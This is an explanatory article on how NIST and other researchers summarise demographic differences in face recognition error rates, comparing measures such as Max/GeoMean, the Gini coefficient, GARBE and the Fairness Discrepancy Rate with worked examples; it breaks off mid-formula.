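# Patrick Grother and NIST's summary measures of demographic differences in face recognition

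## What NIST measures, and why it wanted a summary

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, and border officers and police use it to check passports and look for suspects, respectively. All of it makes mistakes, and most of it makes them more often with some groups of people than with others. A demographic differential is a difference in error rate between groups defined by age, sex, race or region of birth. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, has reported on these differentials since 2017. It avoids the word "bias", which already has several meanings in statistics, sociology and electrical engineering, according to its slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025.

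A small team under Patrick Grother, a computer scientist at NIST, did this work. Grother and his colleagues Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka wrote *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), also known as NIST IR 8280. That study filled more than a thousand pages with charts. The team then looked for a summary measure, a single number that expresses how unequal error rates are across many groups.

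### The testing programme

NIST tests face recognition algorithms in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2024. Companies and a few universities submit the algorithms. NIST runs each one on photographs and records the output, without inspecting how the algorithm works. Developers never see the photographs, so they cannot tune their software to them. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) said that the tests are free and open to developers worldwide, but that they do not certify products and are no substitute for a buyer's own procurement.

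NIST also tests the algorithms as submitted, without retraining them or adapting them to its photographs. Most customers use such software the same way. But many submissions are prototypes, and the figures are for one submitted version, which may differ from the product a customer installs.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

An algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. Developers choose their own scales, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000, and none of the scores is a probability. The owner of the system sets a threshold, and the system declares a match whenever a score reaches it.

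Suppose the threshold is 3.0. A traveller's passport photo and a live picture of her score 3.1, and the gate opens. The next day, in poor lighting, the score is 2.8 and the gate stays shut, which is a false non-match. Then her cousin borrows the passport, scores 3.05 and walks through, which is a false match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that fall below the threshold, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that reach it. Raising the threshold to 3.2 would stop the cousin, but it would also have kept the traveller out on the first day. Changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, and only a better algorithm or better photographs will reduce both.

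The gate performs verification, or 1:1 comparison: one photo against one other, to check a claimed identity. Identification, or 1:N search, compares one photo with a database of N people. Its equivalent of the false match rate is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return somebody at or above the threshold. If a search amounts to N separate comparisons, then

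FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

which is close to N × FMR when that product is small. Grother's example is a casino with photos of 500 known cheats and an algorithm set to a false match rate of one in a million. An innocent visitor then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching one of the cheats, and if 10,000 people visit in a day the casino should expect five false alarms.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) explains that most search algorithms work this way, but a significant minority do not. Some of that minority hold the false positive rate steady as the database grows, so they need a direct 1:N test. Police investigations are another exception, because the operator often sets the threshold to zero and asks for, say, the 50 most similar faces. Every search then returns candidates, whoever the person is, so a differential in the algorithm's false positives no longer matters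 and the outcome depends on the human reviewer.

### One threshold for everybody

A system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the picture, so it applies the same one to everyone. Most of the trouble with false matches starts here. If an algorithm tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another, it will falsely match more pairs from the first group. At a threshold of 3.0, for instance, it might falsely match one pair in 10,000 in group A and one in 100 in group B. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce false matches in group B but cause more false non-matches in both groups.

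Real algorithms can have gaps as wide as those in this invented case. In his 2026 talk, Grother showed results for a 2023 algorithm from the developer Innovatrics. At a single threshold, its false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

Many academic studies hold the false match rate constant across groups and then compare false non-match rates. This gives each group its own threshold, which real systems do not do. Grother and colleagues objected that the method hides differences in false matches and misstates the false non-matches.

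The two errors also tend to have different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or is at the wrong height for a very tall person, will produce more of them. False matches occur even in excellent photographs. On its web page for this work, *FRTE Demographics*, NIST attributes them mainly to anatomical similarity between faces. It says one possible reason for a group's high scores is that the training data contained too few examples of that group.

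### The 2019 study

For NIST IR 8280, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US police mugshots, photos from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and border-crossing photos, which were of lower quality than the rest. According to a NIST news release of December 2019, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied them. The mugshot data recorded race, but the other sets had only country of birth, so the team used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for race.

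The largest experiment on false matches used the application photos. The team compared about 442,000 of them with a similar number of photos of other people, which gave 195 billion pairs of photos, and repeated this for 126 verification algorithms. The team had set each algorithm's threshold on mugshots, aiming for a false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

The false match rate depends heavily on how testers pair strangers. Older tests paired people at random, so a young woman might be compared with an elderly man from another continent. When the team paired people of the same sex, age group and country, the false match rate of the algorithm it used for illustration rose more than tenfold in every country. An impostor would sensibly use the passport of someone who resembles him, so matched pairs give a more realistic rate, and NIST uses them in its present table.

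The main result was that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor below 3. With the application photos, false positives were generally most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. The rate for East Africans was often 100 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, which the team likened to guarding an account with a two-digit PIN instead of a four-digit one. When comparing different people of the same sex and country of birth, one algorithm wrongly matched Polish faces at a rate of 0.000046 and Vietnamese faces at 0.0024, a fifty-fold difference. Women had false positive rates two to five times those of men, and rates were also higher in children and the elderly.

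The highest rates came from Somali faces. The team at first suspected wrong labels or a small sample, but rejected both explanations. The figure for men was based on 1.7 million comparisons, and the rates stayed high when the algorithms compared Somalis with Ethiopians, where the same person is unlikely to have been filed under two identities.

The false negatives followed no such steady pattern. In the mugshots they were lowest for black faces and higher for Asian and American Indian ones, while in the border-crossing photos they were higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The team attributed the discrepancy to image quality. It also warned that the mugshot result might have nothing to do with race, because the time between two photos strongly affects false negatives and could have differed between groups.

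Algorithms varied widely. Overall false negative rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%. Several algorithms from Chinese developers gave low false positive rates on East Asian faces, and one of them, yitu-003 from the Shanghai company Yitu, also did comparatively well on West African faces. Other Chinese algorithms, including Sensetime's, showed the usual higher rates for East Asians. A few search algorithms had no detectable false positive differential, including NEC-3, by many measures the most accurate algorithm NIST had tested, and some from the French company Idemia. Large differentials were common in 2019, but these exceptions show that they were not inevitable. The team did not try to analyse what caused them.

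### A thousand pages of charts

The team advised owners of face recognition systems to know their own algorithm, but the form in which NIST published the results made that hard. The main report had 17 annexes with more than 1,200 pages of charts, usually one chart per algorithm. The annex on false matches between countries alone ran to more than 250 pages. Each page showed a heat map for one sex in one age group, a grid of 24 countries by 24 countries with a colour and a logarithm in each of its 576 cells. With two sexes and five age groups, every algorithm had 57,600 false match rates.

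A buyer comparing two algorithms had to lay two such grids side by side. The report's main pages reproduce the grids for yitu-003 and Imperial College London's imperial-002. The figures below are from three of the cells for men aged 35 to 50, converted from logarithms to ordinary rates.

| Both men born in | imperial-002 | yitu-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 9,100 |
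| Somalia | 1 in 150 | 1 in 400 |

Yitu's algorithm is clearly the more even of the two, but how much more even depends on which groups are compared. The gap between Polish and Vietnamese men shrinks from 44-fold to about 3-fold, while the gap between Polish and Somali men shrinks only from 200-fold to 78-fold. Someone who cares about the worst-off group would describe this improvement very differently from someone who cares about the general spread, even though these two algorithms are easy to rank. If one algorithm were weakest in East Africa and another in East Asia, the grids would not provide a ranking.

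The colours could also mislead readers. A few grids were red nearly everywhere, possibly because a threshold set on mugshots was unsuitable for application photos. An algorithm with a grid like this has a high false match rate in general, which is a different fault from treating groups unequally.

Grother and colleagues had refused to average their results over algorithms, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Their objection does not apply to a summary over groups within one algorithm, since a system typically runs only one. They also wanted a figure that people could rank, because developers in NIST's tests competed mainly to lower their overall false negative rates. The team wrote in 2019 that it planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates across groups. Nobody had set a limit on how large a differential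 a biometric system might have, so for the time being the available way to press developers was to compare them with each other.

### From the 2019 report to a running table

NIST released the report on 19 December 2019. In March 2021 NIST scientists proposed a first summary measure, the Inequity Rate. A year later John Howard and colleagues at the Maryland Test Facility noted in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) that the measure had seen little practical use and that no one had audited it on a large body of actual error rates.

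NIST set out the options more fully in the summer of 2022, in a draft entitled *FRVT Part 8: Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NIST IR 8429). That July, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that the agency was asking for comments and that its leading candidate was Max/GeoMean, the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. NIST's demographics page dates the draft 12 July 2022, but the list of the programme's publications in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives 30 September, perhaps because of a revision. The July date looks safer, because the same list dates the 2019 report eight days before its release.

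In May 2024 NIST retired the FRVT name. Tests of who is in a picture became FRTE, and tests of other properties of a face picture, such as the person's age, became the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation. The summary figures now appear in a running table on the demographics page, which NIST last updated on 5 March 2025.

Part 8 seems never to have reached a final version. In the publication list, every other report with a NIST number links to a permanent identifier, but Part 8 links to a file on the programme's website, as do two reports still marked as drafts. In June 2026 the demographics page still described its figures as "draft summary measures". According to NIST's slides, however, the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, already required two of them, Max/GeoMean and the Gini coefficient, which is a measure of inequality borrowed from economics.

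## How many error rates become one number

Every summary measure starts from a threshold and each group's error rate at that threshold. The measures differ in whether they subtract or divide the rates, which groups they use, and whether they combine false matches and false non-matches into one figure or report them separately. An invented example will show the effect of these choices. Four groups have false match rates of 1, 2, 4 and 32 per 100,000, and false non-match rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 3%.

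### Measures that combine both errors

The oldest of the measures comes from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland. There, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, called a verification system fair if all groups had the same two error rates at a single threshold. They objected that NIST discussed the two errors separately and so left out the trade-off between them. Their Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) takes the gap between the highest and lowest group for each error, weights the two gaps, and subtracts the total from 1:

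FDR = 1 − [α × (max FMR − min FMR) + (1 − α) × (max FNMR − min FNMR)]

The user chooses α, a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how much false matches matter. A score of 1 means parity.

NIST's Inequity Rate (IR) of 2021 divides where the FDR subtracts:

IR = (max FMR / min FMR)^α × (max FNMR / min FNMR)^(1 − α)

Parity is again 1, but here a larger number is worse.

The Maryland Test Facility then proposed the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), which uses every group and not only the two extremes. It rests on the Gini coefficient. For n groups with error rates x,

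G = [n / (n − 1)] × (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × mean of x)

The factor n / (n − 1) is a small-sample correction. Without it, G could not exceed 0.75 for four groups, even if one group had all the errors. GARBE is the weighted sum of two such coefficients, α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR), and ranges from 0 (parity) to 1.

With equal weights, the invented case has an FDR of 0.9898, an Inequity Rate of 9.8 and a GARBE of 0.57. If the developer made the false match rate the same for all four groups and left the false non-match rates alone, the Inequity Rate would fall to 1.7 and GARBE to 0.17, but the FDR would barely change, rising to 0.9900.

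### The Maryland audit

That near-standstill is a general problem with the FDR. Howard and colleagues found it in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* when they applied the measures to the 2019 mugshot results. They copied the rates of 126 algorithms by hand out of NIST's PDF, for eight groups by race and sex, and judged each measure by three criteria:

1. Both kinds of error should affect the score to an understandable degree, at ordinary weights and realistic error rates.
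2. The scale should have recognisable reference points, most simply a minimum and a maximum.
3. The score should be computable when a group has no errors at all.

Biometric Update called these criteria "measures", but they are tests that a measure has to pass.

The FDR fails the first criterion. More than 95% of the algorithms scored between 0.9 and 1, because false matches are far rarer than false non-matches and the differences between groups are therefore much smaller. In one algorithm's results, false non-match rates ran from 1.29% to 6.54% and false match rates from 0.001% to about 0.05%. The first gap is more than 100 times the second, so the two contribute equally only when α, the weight on false matches, is about 0.99. Across all the algorithms, the median contribution of false matches passed one half only at a weight of 0.99. The same imbalance appears in Idiap's own demonstration,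 where a deliberately unfair synthetic system scored 0.750 at a strict threshold. The false match rates of all three groups rounded to zero, so the whole drop from 1 came from false non-match rates of 11%, 32% and 61%.

A defender of the FDR could argue that a weight of 0.99 is reasonable, because an operator who sets a threshold that makes false matches a hundred times rarer has already decided that a false match is much worse. But users need to know this in advance, and Howard and colleagues pointed out that nobody had documented it.

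The Inequity Rate meets only the first of the three criteria. Its scores ran from 2.4 to 26.4 at equal weights and up to 63.1 at other weights, and they have no upper limit in principle. If the best group has no errors, the formula divides by zero. GARBE met all three criteria, with scores between 0.165 and 0.618. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) reached the same conclusion for software that recognises speakers by voice. However, Howard and colleagues wrote both the criteria and GARBE, and the speaker study used the same criteria, so its agreement is weaker support than it looks.

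Howard and colleagues also pointed out that a tester can cheat by merging groups. If three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, the Gini coefficient is 0.25, but merging the first two gives 10 and 10, which lowers the coefficient to 0. That example uses error counts. With error rates, merging two equally bad groups changes little, so a tester would instead merge a bad group with a good one. In the invented case, pooling the group at 1 per 100,000 with an equally large group at 32 per 100,000 lowers the Gini coefficient for false matches from 0.81 to 0.64. It also lowers Max/GeoMean from 8 to 3.2. Howard and colleagues recommended that testers state their groups and group sizes along with the score.

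### The measures in NIST's table

NIST's running table reports the two errors separately, so nobody has to choose a weight. It has five summary columns for each error. In the invented case, the false match rates have an arithmetic mean of 9.75 and a geometric mean of 4 (the fourth root of 1 × 2 × 4 × 32). The five columns for these rates are as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
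| Max/min | 32 / 1 | 32 |
| Max/arithmetic mean | 32 / 9.75 | 3.3 |
| Max/GeoMean | 32 / 4 | 8 |
| Log spread | mean of the absolute values of log₁₀(rate / 4) | 0.45 |
| Gini | 190 / (2 × 16 × 9.75) | 0.61, or 0.81 corrected |

The log spread is the least familiar measure. A value of 0.45 means that a typical group's rate is a factor of 10^0.45, or 2.8, above or below the geometric mean. NIST describes its Gini coefficient column as the mean absolute difference across groups divided by the mean, which omits the 2 in the denominator. Taken literally, this would give 1.22 here, above the coefficient's maximum, so the description is presumably shorthand.

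Changing one or two of the rates shows how differently the five behave.

| Rates per 100,000 | Max/min | Max/mean | Max/GeoMean | Log spread | Gini, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 32 | 32 | 3.3 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 0.1, 2, 4, 32 | 320 | 3.4 | 14.2 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0, 2, 4, 32 | undefined | 3.4 | undefined | undefined | 0.86 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3,200 | 3,200 | 4.0 | 253 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
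| 1, 32, 32, 32 | 32 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

### Very low rates and zeros

In the second row, the best group's error rate has fallen to a tenth of what it was. No group is worse off, yet every measure has risen, and max/min has risen tenfold. A developer who improves an algorithm for the group it already serves best will get a worse score.

The Part 8 draft dealt with this problem, according to Biometric Update. NIST wanted to avoid suggesting that an algorithm with a near-zero rate for one group and a low rate for another was worse than an algorithm that was less accurate for both. The max/min ratio gives that impression, since it is 30 for an algorithm with rates of 0.1 and 3 but only 2 for one with rates of 20 and 40.

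The ratios fail if any group's measured error rate is zero, because the geometric mean is calculated from a product and so is also zero. NIST gives no rule for this case in its column definitions. Vemury and Howard still listed it as an open question for the international standard in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (November 2022). Zeros are rarer in large samples but still possible. If comparisons were independent, a group with a true false match rate of one in a million would show no false matches in 1.7 million comparisons about 18% of the time.

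Researchers have patched the formulas in different ways. In *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024) used a version of Max/GeoMean that combines both errors, and added a constant of 0.00001 in the denominator. Their printed formula adds it to the product of all the groups' rates before taking the root. For four groups with false match rates near 1 in 1,000, that product is about 10⁻¹². The constant would be far larger, and would push the false match part of the score far below 1, the value that ought to mean parity. This may only be a slip in the printed formula, but it shows how much a patch can change the score.

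The Gini coefficient's main advantage over Max/GeoMean is that it needs no adjustment when a group's error rate is zero, but it can still be uninformative when errors are few. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked general-purpose AI models that accept images to compare faces from four ethnic groups. At a false match rate of 0.1%, both max/min and Max/GeoMean were infinite for every model that reached that setting, while the Gini coefficients ranged from 0.387 to 0.750. Three of the four groups had 800 comparisons or fewer, so the expected number of false matches in each was less than one, and the coefficients mostly reflect which groups a few errors happened to fall in.

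### Why NIST preferred Max/GeoMean

The Part 8 draft added two criteria to the three Maryland criteria and found no measure perfectly suited to the results, as Biometric Update reported. It favored Max/GeoMean, which is surprising on the Maryland criteria alone because that measure, like the Inequity Rate, has no upper limit and fails when a group's error rate is zero.

One very low rate affects Max/GeoMean less than it affects max/min, because the geometric mean draws on all the groups. Öztürk and colleagues also point out this advantage. In the invented case, a tenfold cut in the best group's rate multiplies Max/GeoMean by only 1.8. NIST's false match table has 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes), and there the same cut would raise Max/GeoMean by less than 5%.

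Max/GeoMean stays sensitive to the worst-off group's error rate. When that rate rises a hundredfold, to 3,200, Max/GeoMean goes from 8 to 253. The ratio of the highest rate to the arithmetic mean barely changes, because the worst-off group dominates the mean too, and the ratio can never exceed the number of groups. The corrected Gini coefficient is already near its upper limit. Max/GeoMean's sensitivity is useful because the gaps in false match rates are often very wide, and it can distinguish bad gaps from very bad ones.

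The last row of the table is the strongest argument against relying on Max/GeoMean. Two groups' error rates rise from 2 and 4 to 32 and no group's rate falls, yet Max/GeoMean improves from 8 to 2.4. A buyer who saw only that measure would choose the algorithm that fails more people. The Gini coefficient also improves, from 0.81 to 0.32. Both measures express how unequal the rates are, and the rates are fairly equal once three of the four groups do equally badly. Max/min stays at 32 because it depends only on the highest and lowest rates, and only the log spread gets worse.

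### When measures disagree

Disagreements like this also occur with real software. In the test by Öztürk and colleagues, the face-specialised model FaceLLM-8B had a Max/GeoMean of 1.33 across ethnic groups at one setting, and the general model Valley2 had 1.28, so Valley2 was fairer by that measure. FaceLLM-8B was fairer by the Gini coefficient, with 0.092 against 0.130 for Valley2, and also by Max/min.

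The testing company Fime and academic partners compared 19 measures under varied conditions and concluded that no single one can reliably assess demographic bias (Sanon, *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, October 2026). Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* says that the right measure depends on the type of bias being assessed. Another paper with almost the same title, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), proposes an index of how far the measures contradict each other for a given model.

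The measures disagree because they capture different things, such as how badly the worst-off group fares or how widely error rates vary across groups, not because they are arbitrary. The disagreement is an obstacle for anyone who wants to certify a product with one number. It matters less to someone who has decided what to measure, and NIST at least makes it visible by printing five figures side by side.

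### Sampling error

Measured error rates vary by chance, and a ratio can magnify the variation. In *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023) complained that researchers studying fairness measures had mostly ignored this. They simulated a system with an underlying false non-match rate of 2.5% for everybody and ten attempts per person, and divided people into groups at random. They then used the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the data to see how much the results varied.

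With 1,200 people in six groups, the 95th percentile of the largest ratio between a group's resampled rate and its measured rate was 2.52. With three groups it was 1.64, because fewer groups mean more people in each and fewer chances for an outlier. With 400 people in six groups it was 290. Each group had about 667 attempts, and even a resample with a single error would typically give a ratio of only about 17, so the 290 must come largely from resamples with no errors.

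On real mugshots of 13,160 people, the method separated clear differences from doubtful ones. False non-match rates were 5.3% for white people and 2.4% for black people, and 5.7% for women and 2.5% for men. The rates for white people and for women lay outside the range that chance would explain. The rate was 3.5% for people aged 17 to 30 and 2.4% for those over 45, a ratio of more than 1.4, but both rates lay within that range.

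NIST can reply that its samples are much larger, and Schuckers and colleagues acknowledge that its reports give bootstrap estimates of variability. Chance is unlikely to explain a fifty-fold difference in false matches over millions of comparisons. It is a bigger concern for false non-matches, where the differences are usually small, and for close rankings between algorithms. The summary columns in NIST's table don't include a margin of error.

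Estimating the uncertainty in false match rates is difficult because each photo appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Conti and Clémençon show in *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition* that the ordinary bootstrap is invalid for such data and that testers need a version with a recentring step.

### What the international standard adopted

ISO/IEC 19795-10 ended up close to NIST's table. Vemury and Howard reported that by late 2022 the draft offered a difference or a ratio for comparing two groups, and either Max/GeoMean or a Gini coefficient for more than two. It had dropped measures that combine false matches with false non-matches. That excluded the FDR, the Inequity Rate and GARBE, although the draft kept GARBE's main component, the Gini coefficient. Two accounts of the published standard agree that one figure is not enough but differ on what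 it requires. NIST reads it as requiring both Max/GeoMean and Gini, while Öztürk and colleagues describe it as requiring differences and ratios for each group without prescribing any single measure.

Papers from 2026 already cite the standard, but they do not all compute the same measures. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, apply one threshold to all groups and report a Gini coefficient for each type of error, with the small-sample correction. For comparison with earlier work, they also report figures with a separate threshold for each group, but they advise others to stop doing so. Öztürk and colleagues call their measures equivalent to the standard's but leave out the small-sample correction, which lowers their coefficients by a quarter for four ethnic groups and by half for two sexes.

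Both forms of the coefficient can give a good score to an algorithm that is equally bad for everyone. On a set of difficult face pairs, the model Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini coefficient in the test by Öztürk and colleagues, 0.020, but its error rate was 49%, about what guessing would give. Howard and colleagues had foreseen such cases and recommended plotting fairness against accuracy, then discarding every algorithm that another beats on both. This left nine of their 126 algorithms. The most accurate of the nine, didiglobalface-001, wrongly rejected 0.22% of same-person pairs and had a GARBE of 0.54, while intellifusion-001 rejected 0.38% and had a GARBE of 0.37.

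## What NIST publishes for each algorithm, and what it shows

NIST's running table covers verification and gives each algorithm one row for false matches and another for false non-matches. Heat maps and report cards give the detail behind the rows, and separate tables cover searches.

### Two halves, two thresholds

NIST measures false matches on high-quality frontal portraits. It compares portraits of different people within each of the table's 50 groups, so both people are of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, and then calculates each group's false match rate at that threshold.

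For false non-matches, NIST compares medium-quality photos from airport immigration with good portraits of the same people. It uses a stricter threshold, set at an overall false match rate of 0.00001, and groups people only by region of birth, so a buyer can't learn from these figures whether an algorithm rejects women or older people more often. Because the thresholds differ, no single setting of the software produces both sets of figures. The looser threshold would give lower false non-match rates than those published, and the stricter one would give lower false match rates.

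Both halves start with the algorithm's name, submission date and general false non-match rate, followed by the best and worst groups' rates and then the five summary measures. Readers can use the general rate to look at the more accurate algorithms first, which helps them avoid choosing software that is equally bad for everyone.

The false match half also has five ratios between named groups. Three divide the rate for East Africa, East Asia or South Asia by the rate for Eastern Europe. The other two divide women's rate by men's, and the rate for people over 65 by the rate for those aged 20 to 35. For East Africa, NIST divides the geometric mean of the rates for the region's ten groups (five age ranges, two sexes) by the same mean for Eastern Europe. A ratio of 1 is best. NIST includes no column for West Africa, although the 2019 study found some of the highest rates there.

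### One algorithm, column by column

Grother's June 2026 talk included a chart for innovatrics_011, the 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics, at the same nominal false match rate of 0.00003. The chart covers 60 groups, formed from six countries, five age groups and both sexes. The figures below come from applying the measures in the table's columns to those groups' rates, with one country representing each region. NIST's row uses whole regions, so its values will differ somewhat.

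| Column | innovatrics_011 |
|---|---|
| Best group | 1 in 24,000 (Polish men aged 35 to 50) |
| Worst group | 1 in 72 (Nigerian women over 65) |
| Max/min | 331 |
| Max/arithmetic mean | 8.3 |
| Max/GeoMean | 18 |
| Log spread | 0.45 |
| Gini, uncorrected | 0.61 |
| East Africa / Eastern Europe (Kenya / Poland) | 13 |
| East Asia / Eastern Europe (China / Poland) | 11 |
| South Asia / Eastern Europe (India / Poland) | 10 |
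| Women / men | 3.8 |
| Over 65 / aged 20 to 35 | 4.1 |

The worst group's rate is 331 times the best group's, although none of the ratios between named groups is above 13. The effects of origin, sex and age roughly multiply, and elderly Nigerian women are in a high-rate group for all three. Columns that vary one characteristic at a time will therefore understate their risk.

All 60 rates are above the nominal 1 in 33,000, so the "overall" rate can't be an average over these groups. NIST set its thresholds on mugshots in 2019, and presumably it still sets them on pairs other than these. The geometric mean of the 60 rates is about 1 in 1,300. A buyer who took the nominal rate as the chance of a false match between two people of the same sex, age group and origin would underestimate that chance by a factor of about 25 for a typical group.

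### Heat maps and report cards

The table links to heat maps, which also cover pairs from different groups. In one of Grother's heat maps for the algorithm innovatrics_011, two Polish men falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two Ghanaian men about once in 1,550, or 15 times as often. A Ghanaian and a Nigerian falsely matched about once in 2,400 comparisons, but a Ghanaian and a Pole no more than once in a million. A difference in sex prevents fewer false matches than one might expect. In the chart of all ages, Kenyan males and females aged 12 to 20 falsely matched each other about once in 1,550 comparisons, nearly ten times as often as two Polish males of that age.

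Two of Grother's labels do not match his charts, though neither error changes the overall pattern much. He captioned the map of men as covering ages 20 to 35, but for all six countries that also appear in the chart of all ages, the map's figures match those for ages 35 to 50. The chart of all ages shows a rate of about 1 in 19,500 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, but he labeled it 1 in 16,000.

NIST publishes a separate report card for each algorithm. The verification cards tabulate error rates, differentials and summary measures, and chart false match rates across demographic groups. Since June 2022, NIST has attached a note on what those rates would mean for searches.

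Search algorithms have their own cards, which include a chart of how the false positive rate changes as the database grows. NIST cites Sensetime's sensetime_006 as an algorithm whose rate grows in proportion to the database size, and NEC's nec_005 as one whose rate does not. The card for ntechlab_009, which Grother showed in his talk, also plots the similarity scores of mugshot pairs taken up to 18 years apart against several thresholds. A police force with an old mugshot collection could use this plot to judge when true matches will start to fall below its threshold.

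### Results from 2022 to 2026

When NIST first published Max/GeoMean values in July 2022, almost all those for false non-matches were between 1 and 2, but those for false matches ranged from slightly over 6 to over 300, according to Biometric Update. Even the algorithm with the lowest false match value therefore falsely matched its worst group at about six times the typical rate. The 18 calculated above for innovatrics_011 would be towards the low end of the false match range. In slides from the same year, NIST called the false match differentials "massive even in cooperative images", meaning photos of people who are facing the camera and trying to be recognised.

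Some developers were already doing better, or claimed to be. *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, a Biometric Update article on the September 2022 update, says that Idemia reported nearly identical false match rates across groups.

The current demographic table dates from 5 March 2025. That summer NIST suspended its face and iris tests until 8 September to upgrade its computers and introduce new datasets (Biometric Update, 2025). It has continued to publish verification results since then. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a March 2026 update with algorithms from two new developers and half a dozen returning ones. The table predates these submissions, so a buyer considering a 2026 algorithm may need its report card instead.

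The most recent account, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 21 September 2026), reported that the top of the ranking had changed but the differences between groups remained. This agrees with NIST's own assessment of December 2025, which found that some developers had dealt with their differentials since 2019, but that the leading algorithms still generally had uneven error rates across groups. The groups with more false positives were broadly the same as in 2019.

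It is harder to say how far the gaps have narrowed overall. The range of 6 to over 300 covers the whole field in 2022, including poor algorithms that few people would buy. New datasets also make it risky to compare old scores with new ones.

### NIST's explanations

NIST attributes uneven false positives to a lack of diverse training data and to developers not training their algorithms to equalise false positive rates across groups. The results for Chinese algorithms support the training data explanation, because the developer's country should make no difference if East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart. Grother showed a December 2020 algorithm from the Chinese company Cloudwalk as an example of low false match rates on Chinese faces, and NIST noted in 2022 that some Chinese algorithms had higher rates in Europe.

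This evidence is indirect, however, because NIST does not examine the training data. A shortage of faces from particular countries also can't explain why, in the chart for innovatrics_011, women had a higher false match rate than men in all 30 combinations of country and age group, including in Poland. A general shortage of women in the training data might explain that, but nobody outside the company can check.

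NIST attributes false negatives mainly to photography, including overexposure of fair skin, but ageing also contributes. Grother reported that, in a test with a database of 1.6 million people, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who appeared in the database only as young teenagers, ten years earlier. At other ages, men were easier to recognise than women. The false non-match half of the table has no age groups, so it can't show these patterns.

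According to NIST, Canmetin and colleagues complained that the agency's test images were "overly ideal" compared with those in real deployments. NIST conceded that it lacks images with every possible defect, but replied that large false positive differentials appear even in good portraits, so bad photos are not needed to produce them. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that the tests hide the problem, but it leaves open how large the gaps are in practice. NIST acknowledges that poor photos may widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm. Poor photos can also cause false matches. Grother showed an image of only 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against a photo of a stranger.

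### From pairs to searches

After the 2019 report, some readers asked why a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 mattered. NIST answered that a search may repeat the comparison thousands or millions of times. Under the binomial model, the formula given earlier for N separate comparisons, a small false match rate per comparison quickly becomes a large one for the whole search.

Take the Polish and Ghanaian men again, and suppose each searches against a database of 1,000 men from his own group that doesn't include him. At the threshold in the heat map,

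Poland: 1 − (1 − 1/24,000)^1,000 ≈ 4%

Ghana: 1 − (1 − 1/1,550)^1,000 ≈ 48%

For Nigerian women over 65, at 1 in 72, a false alarm would be practically certain.

A sensible operator would not run searches at this threshold. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 searches for the Ghanaian men requires a false match rate of one in a million, about 650 times lower than at this threshold. Grother described raising the threshold as the typical remedy when a database grows, though the system then misses more of the people who are in the database.

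Operators often use the threshold the developer recommends, but NIST warns that the developer may have calibrated it on a different mix of people. NIST advises operators to test the system themselves and set the threshold for whichever group has the highest false positive rate.

Real databases are mixed, so the calculation needs a false match rate for every pair of groups. NIST extends the model as follows. If the database holds nⱼ people from group j, and FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group j, then

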